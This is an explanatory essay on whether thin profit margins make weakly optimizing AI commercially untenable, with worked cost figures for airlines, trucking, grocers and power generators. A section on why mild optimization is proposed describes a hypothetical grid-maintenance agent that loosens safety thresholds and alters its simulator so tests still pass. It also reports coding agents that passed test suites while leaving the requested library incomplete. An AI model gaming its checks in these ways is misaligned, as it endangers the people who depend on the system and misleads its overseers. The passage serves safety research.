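# Thin profit margins and why a one percent efficiency gain can decide competition

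## The claim, where it comes from and the steps it depends on

Airlines earn very little on each passenger. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) forecast in June that the world's airlines would make a net profit of $4.50 per passenger in 2026, on revenue (including cargo) of about $228 per passenger. This is a bad year, with a war in the Middle East and jet fuel almost 70 percent more expensive than in 2025, but even in 2025 the profit was only $9.10 per passenger. Trucking companies, grocers and some power producers also keep only a few cents of each dollar of sales as profit.

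Where profits are this thin, a one percent difference in costs can equal a large part of them. An argument about artificial intelligence starts from this fact. Some AI safety researchers propose systems designed to stop short of the best plan they could find, because a powerful search under an imperfect goal can turn up something dangerous. The argument is that airlines and similar firms could never afford such a system, because it would cost them about one percent, and a difference of that size decides which firms stay in the market.

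Operating margin is profit from operations, before interest and tax, as a share of revenue. IATA expects airlines to make $48.0 billion of operating profit in 2026 on revenue of $1,165 billion, a margin of 4.1 percent. Net margin is profit after interest and tax as a share of revenue, and IATA expects a net profit of $23.0 billion, or 2.0 percent. The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require on the money they have invested in a firm. IATA puts it at 8.5 percent for airlines and expects them to earn 4.3 percent, so the industry can report a profit while earning only about half of what its investors require.

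The optimality gap is how much more a plan costs than the cheapest plan that would work, as a percentage of the cheapest plan's cost. An airline, for example, has to plan which aircraft flies which route, who crews it and how much fuel it carries. If the cheapest crew schedule for a month costs $10.0 million and the airline uses one that costs $10.1 million, the gap is 1 percent. The percentage applies only to the costs that the plan governs. Fuel makes up 31.4 percent of airlines' operating expenses in IATA's forecast, so an airline that burns 1 percent more fuel than it needs raises its total costs by about 0.3 percent.

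### Where the one percent comes from

The one percent slogan goes back to General Electric, which builds jet engines and gas turbines. In November 2012 the company published a report on the "industrial internet", its term for sensors and analytical software fitted to large machines. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can Sensors Fuel Productivity Growth?* credits the report to the strategist Peter Evans and the chief economist Marco Annunziata. Headlines such as AFP's *GE says 'Industrial Internet' could be worth trillions* (2012) featured the biggest totals, but a much smaller estimate was easy to repeat. GE calculated that using 1 percent less fuel would save airlines $30 billion over 15 years.

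GE's *Industrial Internet* (2013), the European edition of the report, repeats the figure under the heading "Power of just 1 percent" and adds similar ones for fuel in gas-fired power plants ($66 billion) and rail freight ($27 billion). The Industrial Internet Consortium's *Introductory White Paper* restated the aviation saving as $2 billion a year, which implies a yearly fuel bill of about $200 billion. IATA expects a bill of $350 billion for 2026, and one percent of that would be $3.5 billion.

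These figures are all totals for a whole industry, so they don't show which firm would win. Suppose every airline bought the same software and cut its fuel use by the same percentage. Together the airlines would save the $30 billion, or their passengers would if fares fell, but no airline would gain on another. If only one airline made the saving, the industry total would barely change, but that airline would become cheaper to run than its rivals. Economists treat a shared cost change, which is a rise or fall that affects all competing firms alike, very differently from a private cost difference, which is an advantage or disadvantage that one firm has and its rivals do not. The argument about AI depends on a private cost difference, whereas GE added up a shared cost change.

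Pricing consultants had been making a one percent argument about single companies for some time. In *Managing Price, Gaining Profit*, Marn and Rosiello (1992) used the average economics of 2,463 companies to calculate how a 1 percent improvement in price, costs or sales volume would affect operating profit. A 1 percent higher price raised it by 11.1 percent, provided no sales were lost. A 1 percent cut in variable costs (those that rise and fall with output) raised it by 7.8 percent, a 1 percent increase in sales volume by 3.3 percent, and a 1 percent cut in fixed costs by 2.3 percent.

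These numbers correspond to a company that spends about $70 of every $100 in sales on variable costs and $21 on fixed costs, which leaves an operating profit of $9. A 1 percent price increase that adds $1 to that profit raises it by 11 percent. Marn and Rosiello describe, in disguised form, a battery maker with a return on sales of about 7 percent, for which a 1 percent price increase was worth 14 percent of operating profit. The battery maker raised its average price by 3 percent, volume stayed flat, and operating profit rose 42 percent.

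Marn had published an earlier version in a 1990 Wall Street Journal column, using a round 10 percent instead of 11.1. According to Consulting Magazine (2005), more than 100 executives called him about it. His arithmetic is about one firm, which makes it closer to the AI argument than GE's totals are. But he assumes that sales volume stays the same and leaves competitors out of the calculation.

### Why anyone would build an AI that optimizes weakly

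Weak optimization, also called mild or soft optimization, means designing an AI system to choose a good plan without searching for the best one, as a safety measure. GreaterWrong's *Mild optimization* gives the example of painting one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a hard optimizer keeps going because it can always take another step to raise the probability of a pink car from 0.999 to 0.9999. Telling the system to accept any plan above a certain standard does not quite solve this, since an extreme plan also meets the standard. One proposed design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the better plans that a trusted source would produce.

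People cannwrite down everything they care about, and an AI that searches hard for a high score tends to find whatever they left out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which trip when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The operator can patch that loophole once somebody notices it, but there are too many others to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, an objective safe enough for a very capable agent would need an impractical amount of information from its designer. (The proof assumes that the value of one outcome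 reveals nothing about the value of another, except within groups of similar outcomes.) A milder version of the problem already happens in practice. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, had two commercial coding agents rebuild a data table as a reusable software library, and in 12 of 18 runs the agents could check their work against 222 tests. In 7 of those 12 runs, the agent passed 221 or 222 tests while parts of the requested library were missing or unused, because it had put the tested behavior into a demonstration program instead. Ma and colleagues do not count this as reward hacking, since the tests themselves were sound, although they did not check where the code had to go.

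Demanding proof does not fully solve the problem, because a proof covers only what its specification covers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. If the specification is too weak, *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) warns, the verifier may certify a faulty program. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) constructed a small example in *Pre-QED*. Their specification describes a program that opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it, and for that use a machine-checked proof rules out crashes on every input up to 64 megabytes. A program that reads twice, which is also legal, makes the same library read past the end of its memory, even though the proof is correct. No optimizer was set to search for that gap,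 but an AI that searches a huge space of plans and may use any plan the verifier passes is in effect always searching for such gaps. Errors in the world model can be exploited too. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), an agent with a rich enough set of strategies will inevitably have some that exploit the model's errors, although a looser definition of exploitation leaves room for exceptions.

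People can adjust how hard a system optimizes. Marklund and colleagues model this by multiplying the agent's score by a number, λ, and subtracting a penalty for straying from harmless baseline behavior. As λ grows, the agent goes from staying close to the baseline to pursuing the score as hard as it can. They prove that even a very crude objective can do better than the baseline at some value of λ, but the theorem shows only that a suitable objective and value exist, not how to find them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more cautious account of the equivalent setting on a quantilizer, in which turning it up seems to improve performance but also raises the risk, until the system fails, which may happen suddenly. A commenter on the forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* wrote that there will always be a temptation to let the agent optimize a little more. That temptation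 would presumably be stronger for a firm that earns $4.50 per customer than for most others.

### The argument in five premises

Safety researchers have themselves doubted that weak optimization is worth its price. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers satisficers (agents that take the first option above a threshold) and quantilizers. Its verdict is that "we do not expect it will be a cost-effective safety mitigation", because the restriction weakens an agent's planning everywhere, including where there is no danger. This is a judgement with no measurement behind it, and it concerns performance in general. The argument from thin margins turns it into a claim about which firms survive:

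1. In some industries, margins are so thin that a small cost difference, of around one percent, is a large share of a firm's profit.
2. The difference stays with the firm that has it. Rivals do not soon acquire the same advantage or the same handicap, and the firm's customers do not absorb it through the prices they pay.
3. Competition removes the costlier firm or forces it to change its methods.
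4. Weak optimization raises a firm's costs by at least that much.
5. Weak optimization brings the firm nothing that offsets the cost, such as fewer expensive accidents or cheaper insurance.

The conclusion is that weak optimization is commercially untenable in these industries.

In an invented example, two airlines each have revenue of $10 billion and operating costs of $9.6 billion, so each makes an operating profit of $400 million. One switches to a weakly optimizing planning system, which raises its costs by 1 percent, or $96 million, and cuts its profit to $304 million. It cannot raise fares to cover the loss, since passengers would move to the other airline, which has kept its hard optimizer and has no extra cost to recover. Each year, the other airline can spend the $96 million difference on lower fares or newer aircraft. The cautious airline gets no refund from its insurer and has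 no fewer accidents. Eventually it drops the weak optimizer or goes out of business.

"Untenable" is a strong word, because firms routinely put up with things that cost them money. The argument is that a firm in a thin-margin industry cannot keep paying for weak optimization, whatever its managers think of the safety case.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. If every airline had to plan with the same weak optimizer, costs would rise for all of them and none would fall behind. If firms with higher costs can survive for decades, the lower profit annoys shareholders but the airline keeps the weak optimizer. And if a weak optimizer added only a twentieth of a percent to total costs, it would reduce the cautious airline's $400 million profit by $4.8 million, and the one percent in the first premise would not apply.

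Only the fourth and fifth premises involve AI. The other three are about margins, prices and competition, and would apply equally to spare aircraft, extra maintenance or any other precaution that one firm pays for and its rivals skip.

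## How a thin margin magnifies a small cost difference

The first premise is that a cost difference of around one percent equals a large share of profit in thin-margin industries. This depends on how thin the margin is and which costs the one percent is measured against. GE's slogan referred to one percent of fuel costs, while the pricing consultants' slogan referred to one percent of a whole category of costs. For the same firm, these two amounts can differ by a factor of three or more.

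Take a firm with revenue R and operating margin m. Its operating profit is mR, and the rest of its revenue, (1 − m)R, goes on costs. Suppose one item, such as fuel, makes up a share s of those costs, and the firm finds a way to spend a fraction g less on it. It saves g × s × (1 − m)R. Dividing that by the profit, mR, makes the revenue cancel:

**rise in operating profit = s × g × (1 − m) / m**

The last part, (1 − m)/m, is the ratio of costs to profit, and it grows quickly as the margin shrinks. It is 3 at a margin of 25 percent, 9 at 10 percent, 24 at 4 percent, 49 at 2 percent and 99 at 1 percent. A firm with a 1 percent margin that cuts all its costs by 1 percent almost doubles its profit. If its costs rise by 1 percent instead, it has almost no profit left.

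The formula gives Marn and Rosiello's published figure of 7.8 percent for their average company. Variable costs were $70 of the company's $91 in total costs, so s is 0.77, and the ratio of costs to profit is about 10. Both calculations assume that prices and sales volume stay the same.

For a weak optimizer, g is the optimality gap and s is the share of costs that the planner controls.

### Airlines

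In IATA's June forecast for 2026, airlines spend $1,117 billion and make $48.0 billion of operating profit. One percent of the fuel bill is $3.5 billion, or 7 percent of that profit, and one percent of all costs is $11.2 billion, or 23 percent. The operating profit is about $9.40 for each of 5.1 billion passengers. Saving one percent of fuel would add 69 cents to that, and saving one percent of all costs would add $2.19.

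The larger number makes the argument sound alarming, but it's harder to justify. To reach it, an AI system would have to raise every cost an airline has by 1 percent, including airport charges and the rent on aircraft already leased. Labor is the largest cost after fuel, at $271 billion, and 1 percent of it would be 5.6 percent of operating profit. But a crew scheduling system controls only part of that bill. It has no influence on accountants' pay and little on pilots' basic salaries.

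Interest payments magnify the difference again. Airlines must pay interest out of operating profit whatever they spend on fuel, so the same $3.5 billion, before any extra tax on it, is 15 percent of their expected net profit of $23.0 billion.

These percentages also vary a great deal from year to year. In 2025 airlines made $76.4 billion of operating profit, with a fuel bill of $252 billion and total costs of $989 billion. A one percent saving on fuel would have equaled 3 percent of operating profit, and a one percent saving on all costs 13 percent. The outlook has worsened since June. IATA now expects the industry's operating profit to fall to $38.5 billion in 2027 and its fuel bill to reach a record $438 billion, according to *Airline Profits to Shrink in 2027 as Fuel Bill Hits Record* (Satubaldina, 2026). The accompanying revenue forecast is $1,315 billion, according to *Airlines globally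 likely to earn just $2.7 per passenger in 2027* (Prokerala, 2026).

| Year | Operating profit | Operating margin | 1% of fuel as a share of operating profit | 1% of all costs as a share of operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $76.4 billion | 7.2% | 3% | 13% |
| 2026 (June forecast) | $48.0 billion | 4.1% | 7% | 23% |
| 2027 (December forecast) | $38.5 billion | 2.9% | 11% | 33% |

Saving one percent of fuel is worth more than three times as large a share of profit in 2027 as in 2025, because fuel costs 1.7 times as much and profit has halved. A fuel planner that is equally good in both years looks far more important in 2027 because its savings are compared with a smaller profit.

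Expressing a cost change as a percentage of profit stops being useful when profit is near zero or negative. IATA's June forecast put African airlines' net margin at 0.2 percent for 2026, so a cost change equal to 1 percent of their revenue would be five times their net profit. For airlines in the Middle East, it forecast a net margin of minus 6.1 percent, after 9.4 percent in 2025, and a percentage of a loss means little. Percentage points of margin are a steadier measure. Saving 1 percent of fuel was worth 0.24 points of airlines' operating margin in 2025 and will be worth 0.33 points in 2027.

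Airlines have thin margins even in ordinary years. According to IATA's *Airline profits hit record high but margins stay thin* (2025), the industry's net margin has never exceeded 5 percent.

### Trucking

Some trucking companies have much thinner margins than airlines. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), a nonprofit that does research for the trucking industry, surveys carriers' costs every year. ATRI (2026) put the average cost of running a truck in 2025 at $2.336 per mile, or $1.854 without fuel, so fuel cost 48 cents a mile, about 21 percent of the total. Truckload carriers, which fill a whole trailer for one customer, had an average operating margin below 1.0 percent.

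At a 1 percent margin, a carrier with average costs earns 2.4 cents a mile. Using 1 percent less fuel would save it about half a cent a mile, or 20 percent of that profit. Cutting all its costs by 1 percent would save 2.3 cents, nearly as much as the entire profit. Trucks averaged 85,991 miles in 2025, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), so at this margin the average truck would cost about $201,000 a year to run and earn its owner about $2,000. Saving 1 percent of the fuel would add roughly $410 to those earnings.

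The full ATRI report also lists the smaller items separately, and *Trucking Fleets Faced Record Operating Costs During Third Year of Freight Recession* (Lockridge, 2026) gives ATRI's figure for drivers. The last column below applies the formula to each item at a 1 percent margin.

| Cost item, 2025 | Cents per mile | Share of costs | 1% saving as a share of operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver wages and benefits | 102.8 | 44% | 44% |
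| Fuel | 48.2 | 21% | 20% |
| Trucks and trailers | 40.4 | 17% | 17% |
| Repair and maintenance | 21.5 | 9% | 9% |
| Insurance premiums | 10.6 | 5% | 4% |
| Tires | 5.0 | 2% | 2% |
| All costs | 233.6 | 100% | 99% |

The value of a planning system depends on which of these costs it reduces. Software that only advises drivers on speed and braking mainly saves fuel. Software that chooses routes and loads can reduce the number of miles driven, and each mile avoided saves fuel, tires, maintenance and, where the carrier pays drivers by the mile, wages. Together these come to about $1.57 a mile. Delivering the same freight with 1 percent fewer miles would raise a carrier's profit by about two thirds, more than three times the gain from using 1 percent less fuel per mile. So the premise that a 1 percent efficiency gain can decide competition looks strong for a truckload carrier when the AI does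 the dispatching.

The calculation combines a cost figure for the whole industry with a margin for one part of it, and Lockridge notes that truckload carriers were underrepresented among ATRI's respondents. A given carrier's true figures could easily differ by several points, but with a margin this small, errors of that size don't change the conclusion.

The effect of a small cost difference varies across the trucking industry. Tank carriers averaged a 4.0 percent margin, so one percent of their fuel cost equals about 5 percent of profit, while flatbed carriers lost 0.5 percent of revenue. Less-than-truckload carriers, which combine several customers' shipments in one trailer and sort them at terminals, did much better. One of them, Old Dominion Freight Line, spent 76.7 percent of its revenue on operating costs in the fourth quarter of 2025 and kept 23.3 percent, so one percent of its total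 costs equals about 3 percent of operating profit. Old Dominion would still be among the more profitable trucking companies if every plan it ran were 1 percent worse than the best.

A 1 percent fuel saving is also fairly ordinary in trucking. Overdrive's *Trucking's 2025 operating costs hit all-time high* (2026) reports that ATRI's carriers averaged 7.06 miles per gallon in 2021 and 7.43 in 2025, an average improvement of about 1.3 percent a year, though the gain in 2025 was only 0.3 percent.

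### Grocers

Food retailers made an average profit margin of 2.1 percent in 2025, according to *The Food Retailing Industry Speaks 2026* (2026), a survey by FMI, the American food industry's trade association. If that is an operating margin, one percent of all costs equals 47 percent of profit. If it is the margin after interest and tax, the operating margin is higher and the effect is smaller. Margins also varied widely, and roughly 11 percent of retailers made a loss.

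Most of a grocer's costs are for the goods it sells, and better delivery routes do not reduce what it pays for them. Suppose warehouses and trucks account for 5 percent of costs. A 1 percent change in that spending is 0.05 percent of total costs, or about 5 cents on every $100 of sales, and changes profit by 2.3 percent. If the share were 10 percent, profit would change by 4.7 percent. Either way, a grocer could use an AI that plans deliveries somewhat worse than the best and lose less than it would from a small pricing mistake.

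McKinsey's *The State of Grocery North America 2026* (2026) gives examples of what AI agents might achieve in each part of the business. Among its examples are a 1 to 2 percent lower cost of goods sold from better merchandising, which includes deciding what to buy and what to charge for it, and 15 percent savings in stores and the supply chain. If the goods cost a grocer $70 of every $100 in sales, the merchandising gain would be worth 70 cents to $1.40, against a profit of $2.10. If stores and the supply chain cost another $20, a 15 percent saving would be worth $3.00, more than the entire profit.

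These are a consultancy's estimates of potential gains, and McKinsey itself describes most current uses as limited in scope. McKinsey also compares a grocer that uses AI agents with one that doesn't. The relevant comparison here is between two grocers that both use AI, one of which has told its system to stop short of the best plan. That grocer, with its weaker optimizer, would still get whatever part of the gain comes from having a competent planner at all.

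FMI's retailers spent 1.9 percent of sales on technology, almost as much as they earned in profit. If a safer system's higher price raised that spending by a tenth, the extra cost would equal 0.19 percent of the grocer's sales, or about 9 percent of its profit. That is four times the loss from the 1 percent worse delivery plan.

### Margin on sales and return on capital

The main objection to the first premise is that a thin margin is not the same thing as a weak business. Margin compares profit with sales. Investors care about profit compared with the money they have put in, and the two are linked by how quickly a firm turns its capital into sales:

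**return on capital = operating margin × (revenue / capital invested)**

A grocer sells its stock within days or weeks and uses the money to buy more, so it can support a lot of sales with little capital. An airline has to own or lease aircraft that cost tens of millions of dollars each. IATA's June figures give airlines a 4.1 percent margin and a 4.3 percent return on capital, which implies about $96 of capital for every $100 of yearly sales, ignoring tax. Suppose a grocer needs only $20 of capital for the same sales. With a 2.1 percent margin, about half the airlines', it earns $2.10 on that $20. Its return is 10.5 percent, more than twice theirs.

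If both firms have a capital cost of 8.5 percent, IATA's figure for airlines, the airline needs a margin of about 8.2 percent to satisfy its investors and the grocer needs 1.7 percent. By this standard, the airline's 4 percent margin is too low and the grocer's 2 percent is sufficient. Stock returns also suggest that grocers are not close to failing. McKinsey reports that the grocery sector returned 12.2 percent to shareholders in 2025, although the S&P 500 returned 18.3 percent, and such returns depend on share prices as well as profits.

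A thin margin doesn't show that a firm is about to fail, but fast turnover magnifies the effect of cost differences on its return. If the total costs of the grocer, which has a 2 percent margin, rise by 1 percent, it loses 98 cents on every $100 of sales. Because those sales require only $20 of capital, its return falls by 4.9 points, from a healthy 10.5 percent to 5.6 percent, well below what its investors require. The same 1 percent rise lowers the airline's return by about 1 point.

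An AI planner is unlikely to control all of the grocer's costs, which limits the harm a worse plan can do. At the assumed logistics share of 5 percent, a 1 percent worse delivery plan lowers the return from 10.5 percent to just under 10.3 percent.

A 1 percent cut in all costs would lift airlines' return from 4.3 percent to about 5.3 percent, and a 1 percent cut in fuel costs would lift it to 4.6 percent. An airline that made either cut would do better than its rivals but still earn well below its 8.5 percent cost of capital, the return its investors want. In its December forecast, as Satubaldina reports it, IATA expects the gap to widen in 2027, with a return of 3.3 percent and a cost of capital of 8.9 percent.

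### Power generation

Only some electricity producers earn just a few cents on each dollar of sales, because margins depend partly on how much capital a business uses. A public authority approves a regulated utility's prices, which are generally high enough to cover its costs and a fair return on its invested capital. Power plants and lines are expensive compared with the electricity they deliver in a year. If a utility has $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly sales and may earn 7 percent on that capital, its operating margin is 21 percent. One percent of its costs is then less than 4 percent of its operating profit. Many regulators also have utilities pass changes in fuel prices on to customers, so shareholders may see little of a fuel saving.

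Merchant generators sell into wholesale markets without a guaranteed return, and their margins vary by plant and by hour. In many of these markets, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price that every plant receives. When a gas plant sets the price, it earns little more than its fuel costs. A nuclear or hydroelectric plant selling at the same time receives the same price but spends very little on fuel, so its margin over running costs is wide.

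How much a fuel saving raises profit can depend heavily on the price of power. A hypothetical gas plant that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour and spends $32 on gas and $6 on everything else earns $2, a margin of 5 percent. Fuel makes up 84 percent of its costs, and saving 1 percent of it raises profit by 16 percent, far more than for an airline. If a power shortage lifts the price to $60 while gas costs the same, the plant earns $22, and the same saving raises profit by only 1.5 percent. GE's estimate for gas-fired plants covered both thin-margin years and shortage years. The premise that a 1 percent efficiency gain can decide competition fits a merchant gas plant in a poor market, but not regulated utilities or plants that buy little fuel.

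### How large a gap would hurt

The formula can also be used to find the optimality gap that would cause a given loss of profit. Suppose a firm's owners would accept losing a tenth of operating profit for the sake of safety, but not a quarter. An airline in 2026 would lose a quarter if its fuel plans used 3.4 percent more fuel than the best available ones. A truckload carrier with a 1 percent margin would lose that share at 1.2 percent more fuel, and the invented gas plant, in its poor year, at 1.6 percent. The grocer's delivery plans would have to be almost 11 percent worse.

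A quarter is an arbitrary limit, but the spread between these numbers does not depend on it. A weak optimizer with a 2 percent gap would seriously burden the carrier and inconvenience the airline, while the grocer might not notice it. Whether a thin-margin firm can afford weak optimization therefore depends on the firm and the task.

### One percent and the ordinary ups and downs

A one percent saving can be a large share of a thin-margin firm's profit and still be small compared with other changes in its costs. IATA's June figures show airlines' fuel bill rising by $98 billion between 2025 and 2026, which is 28 times the value of a 1 percent fuel saving. Airlines recovered most of the increase in costs through higher revenue. In *2027 Outlook*, her presentation of the December forecast, IATA's chief economist Owens Thomsen expects the fuel bill to rise by another $66 billion in 2027.

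IATA (2025) forecast that airlines would make $72.8 billion in operating profit in 2026, but six months later it cut the forecast to $48.0 billion. The cut of about $25 billion is seven times what the whole industry would save by burning 1 percent less fuel. With profits shifting this much, an airline that switched to a slightly worse fuel planner in January 2026 would have struggled to find the effect in its accounts in June.

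Freight prices swing as widely. The spot rate, which shippers pay for a load without a long-term contract, rose from $1.57 a mile in May 2025 to $2.01 in February 2026, excluding fuel charges (U.S. Bank, 2026). That 44-cent increase is about 19 times one percent of a truck's running costs per mile. Carriers that work mainly under contract received much less of it, since contract rates rose only 0.1 percent in February while spot rates rose 3.6 percent.

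A one percent change in costs can sometimes matter about as much as a change in demand. Old Dominion handled 9.7 percent fewer shipments per day in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, while raising what it charged by weight, before fuel surcharges, by 4.9 percent. Its operating costs rose by 0.8 percentage points as a share of revenue, about as much as if all its costs had risen by 1 percent. In American grocery stores, McKinsey found that the volume of goods sold fell by 1.0 percent in 2025 and prices rose by 2.2 percent, so a 1 percent change in a grocer's total costs would be about as large as an ordinary year's change in its market.

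A bad year ends and usually hits a firm's rivals too, while a worse planning system costs the firm money every year until it replaces the system. If airlines wasted 1 percent of their fuel for five years at 2026 prices, they would lose $17.5 billion, less than the $28.4 billion drop in their operating profit between 2025 and 2026. If they wasted 1 percent of all their spending for five years, they would lose $56 billion, more than the operating profit they expect for 2026.

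## Cost advantages held by one firm and cost changes shared by all

Every airline paid far more for jet fuel in 2026, but most still made a profit because fares also rose. If only one airline's costs had risen, it could not have raised its fares in the same way. The argument's second premise, that a cost difference stays with the firm that has it, depends on this contrast.

Pass-through is the share of a cost change that shows up in the price customers pay. If carrying a passenger costs $10 more and the fare rises by $8, pass-through is 80 percent. It is usually low when only one firm's costs change and high when all firms' costs change together.

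### Two textbook models

In Joseph Bertrand's model of price competition, firms sell identical goods, each sets a price, and all the customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose three firms can each make a unit for $96, and each could supply the whole market. They undercut one another until the price is $96. If one firm's cost then rises by 1 percent, to $96.96, it cannot match its rivals' price without losing money, so it sells nothing. If one firm's cost falls by 1 percent, to $95.04, it can charge a cent less than $96, take the whole market and keep almost the entire saving. But if all three firms' costs rise by 1 percent, the price rises to $96.96 and no firm loses customers to a rival.

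Competition is gentler in the model of Antoine Augustin Cournot, another French mathematician. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers buy all of it. Suppose the price P falls in a straight line as total output Q grows, so that P = a − bQ. A firm with unit cost c earns P − c on each unit. Producing one more unit lowers the price by b on everything the firm already sells, so the firm stops expanding when P − c = bq, where q is its own output. Adding up this condition for all n firms gives the price:

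**P = (a + the sum of all firms' unit costs) / (n + 1)**

A $1 cost rise at one of n firms therefore raises the price by 1/(n + 1) dollars, while the same rise at all n firms raises it by n/(n + 1) dollars. With ten firms, pass-through is 9 percent for a cost rise at one firm and 91 percent for a rise shared by all.

If ten firms each have a unit cost of $96 and sell at $100, a 1 percent cost rise is 96 cents. If it hits only one firm, the price rises by 9 cents and that firm's margin per unit falls from $4.00 to $3.13. Output is proportional to the margin in this model, so the firm loses about 22 percent of its output. Its profit, which is margin times output, falls by 39 percent.

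| | One firm's cost rises by 1% | All ten firms' costs rise by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | +0.09% | +0.87% |
| Output of an affected firm | −22% | −2% |
| Profit of an affected firm | −39% | −4% |
| Profit of an unaffected rival | +4% | no such firm |

A 1 percent cost increase reduces profit nine times as much when one firm bears it alone as when all firms share it. The 39 percent drop also exceeds the 24 percent that the margin formula gives for this firm, because the formula holds sales volume constant.

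More competition widens the gap between the share of a private cost rise that firms pass on and the share of a common one. With only two firms, a firm passes on a third of a cost rise that it alone faces, and both pass on two thirds of a rise that they share. An airline with one rival on a route can therefore bear a private cost rise more easily than an airline with nine.

The second premise also requires that rivals do not soon acquire the same advantage. Suppose a better AI planner cuts unit costs by 1 percent. The first of the ten firms to use it raises its profit by 48 percent, and each of the others loses 4 percent of its profit. Once nine firms have it, each of the nine earns only 9 percent more than before anyone had the planner, because the price has fallen. The tenth firm, which still lacks it, has lost 35 percent. As the planner spreads, the gain from having it mostly disappears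 and the loss from not having it gets much larger. A cautious firm therefore can't wait for its rivals' advantage to fade, because that happens only as other firms adopt the planner too.

These numbers depend on the assumptions. A 4 percent margin with ten equal firms implies that customers buy 2.5 percent less when the market price rises by 1 percent, a fairly sensitive response. Pass-through rates vary with the demand curve, and some curves give more than 100 percent for a shared cost. But under any sensible demand curve, a firm does worse when it alone faces a cost increase than when all its rivals face it too.

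### Where the cheapest firm gets the order

Wholesale electricity partly resembles Bertrand's model because power from different plants is the same to the customer, and the market operator generally calls on the cheapest plants first, adding costlier ones until supply meets demand. Suppose two gas plants of equal size each offer power at their cost of $38 per megawatt-hour, and the operator needs only one. If one plant's cost rises by 1 percent, to $38.38, the operator calls on the other, and the costlier plant earns nothing in that hour.

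However, the all-or-nothing outcome applies only to plants whose running costs are close to the market price. A nuclear plant with running costs of $12 would still run if they rose to $12.12, and it would receive the same price as before because a costlier plant sets the price. Each plant also has limited capacity, so the cheapest one can't take the whole market as the cheapest firm does in Bertrand's model.

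In the spot freight market, a shipper or broker offers a single load, several carriers quote a price, and the lowest acceptable quote often wins. At ATRI's average cost of $2.336 a mile, a 500-mile load costs a carrier $1,168. One percent of that is about $12, which can decide between two otherwise equal bids. But a truck that is 50 miles farther from the pickup point has to drive those miles empty, at a cost of about $117. Truck location will therefore usually matter more than having planning software that is 1 percent better.

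Airlines are closer to Cournot's model because they assign aircraft and crews to routes months ahead and then set fares to fill the seats. Kreps and Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that commit to a capacity and then compete on price can end up with Cournot's result. Airlines' services also differ in departure times, airports and loyalty schemes, and a passenger who wants the 8 a.m. flight won't switch to the noon flight to save $2. Distance protects grocers in a similar way, because few shoppers drive across town to save 1 percent on their bill.

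### The jet fuel shock of 2026

The rise in jet fuel prices in 2026 is a large, recent example of a shared cost change. In June, IATA forecast that airlines' operating costs would rise by about $128 billion from 2025 and revenue by $100 billion, reducing operating margins from 7.2 to 4.1 percent. If airlines had to absorb the whole cost increase with no extra revenue, the 2025 operating profit of $76 billion would become a loss of $52 billion.

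Part of the expected additional revenue came from traffic growth. IATA expected 2.1 percent more passenger traffic, measured by the distance passengers fly, and 0.7 percent more cargo traffic. At 2025 prices, this growth would bring in roughly $20 billion across tickets, cargo and extras such as baggage fees. That leaves about $80 billion from higher prices, equal to 62 percent of the cost increase.

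The December outlook allows a better estimate because passenger traffic hardly grew. Satubaldina reports IATA's new figure for traffic growth in 2026, 0.3 percent, along with forecasts and growth rates for 2027 that imply 2026 revenue of about $1,213 billion. The December column below assumes that 2025 revenue was still $1,065 billion.

| Change from 2025 to 2026 | June forecast | December estimate |
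|---|---|---|
| Fuel bill | +$98 billion | +$122 billion |
| All operating costs | +$128 billion | about +$176 billion |
| Revenue | +$100 billion | about +$148 billion |
| Operating profit | −$28 billion | −$28 billion |
| Passenger traffic | +2.1% | +0.3% |
| Cargo traffic | +0.7% | +5.3% |

Costs turned out almost $50 billion higher than IATA expected in June, but operating profit hardly changed. Traffic growth, mostly in cargo, accounts for only about $11 billion of the extra revenue in the December figures. The remaining $37 billion or so is 78 percent of the cost increase. In Cournot's model with straight-line demand, pass-through of a shared cost is 75 percent with three firms and 80 percent with four. Three or four airlines is a plausible number for a route, though a match between one figure and one model is weak evidence.

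The 78 percent is also an imprecise measure of pass-through. The war closed airspace and grounded flights in the Middle East, where Owens Thomsen puts the fall in passenger traffic at 16.3 percent. Fewer seats would have raised fares on some routes even if fuel had been cheap. Air freight prices rose by 22 percent, according to The STAT Trade Times' *IATA forecasts airline profits to fall in 2027* (2026), in a year when trade in AI-related goods was strong. General inflation also raised prices. By contrast, some airlines had fixed part of their fuel price in advance and may not have fully raised fares yet.

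Profits fell, so airlines' owners bore part of the cost increase. BNN Bloomberg's *Global airline profits tumble on soaring jet fuel costs, IATA says* (2026) describes the declines expected in 2026 and 2027 as the first since the pandemic. Before the war, IATA had expected the net margin in 2026 to match 2025's, so the shock probably caused most of the drop. For 2027, IATA expects costs to rise by about another $110 billion and revenue by about $102 billion, with more than a third of the added revenue coming from additional traffic. The average return fare will be $499, up 4.6 percent, according to CNA's *Airfares set to rise in 2027 as global airline profits tumble* (2026).

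Fuel costs did not rise equally for all airlines. Before the crisis, European airlines had hedged about 70 percent of their fuel needs with contracts that protected them against price rises, while North American airlines had largely stopped hedging. Yet in IATA's June figures, the Europeans' net margin fell more, from 4.5 to 3.1 percent, while the North Americans' fell from 3.5 to 2.5 percent. This is probably partly because an unhedged airline can raise fares at once if its rivals are also unhedged and have to do the same. The comparison is only suggestive, because European airlines also had to deal with strikes and closed Russian airspace.

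Fares rise when fuel costs rise for airlines in general. But an airline that wastes 1 percent of its fuel because of poor flight plans cannot charge passengers extra to cover the waste.

### Pass-through in other studies and contracts

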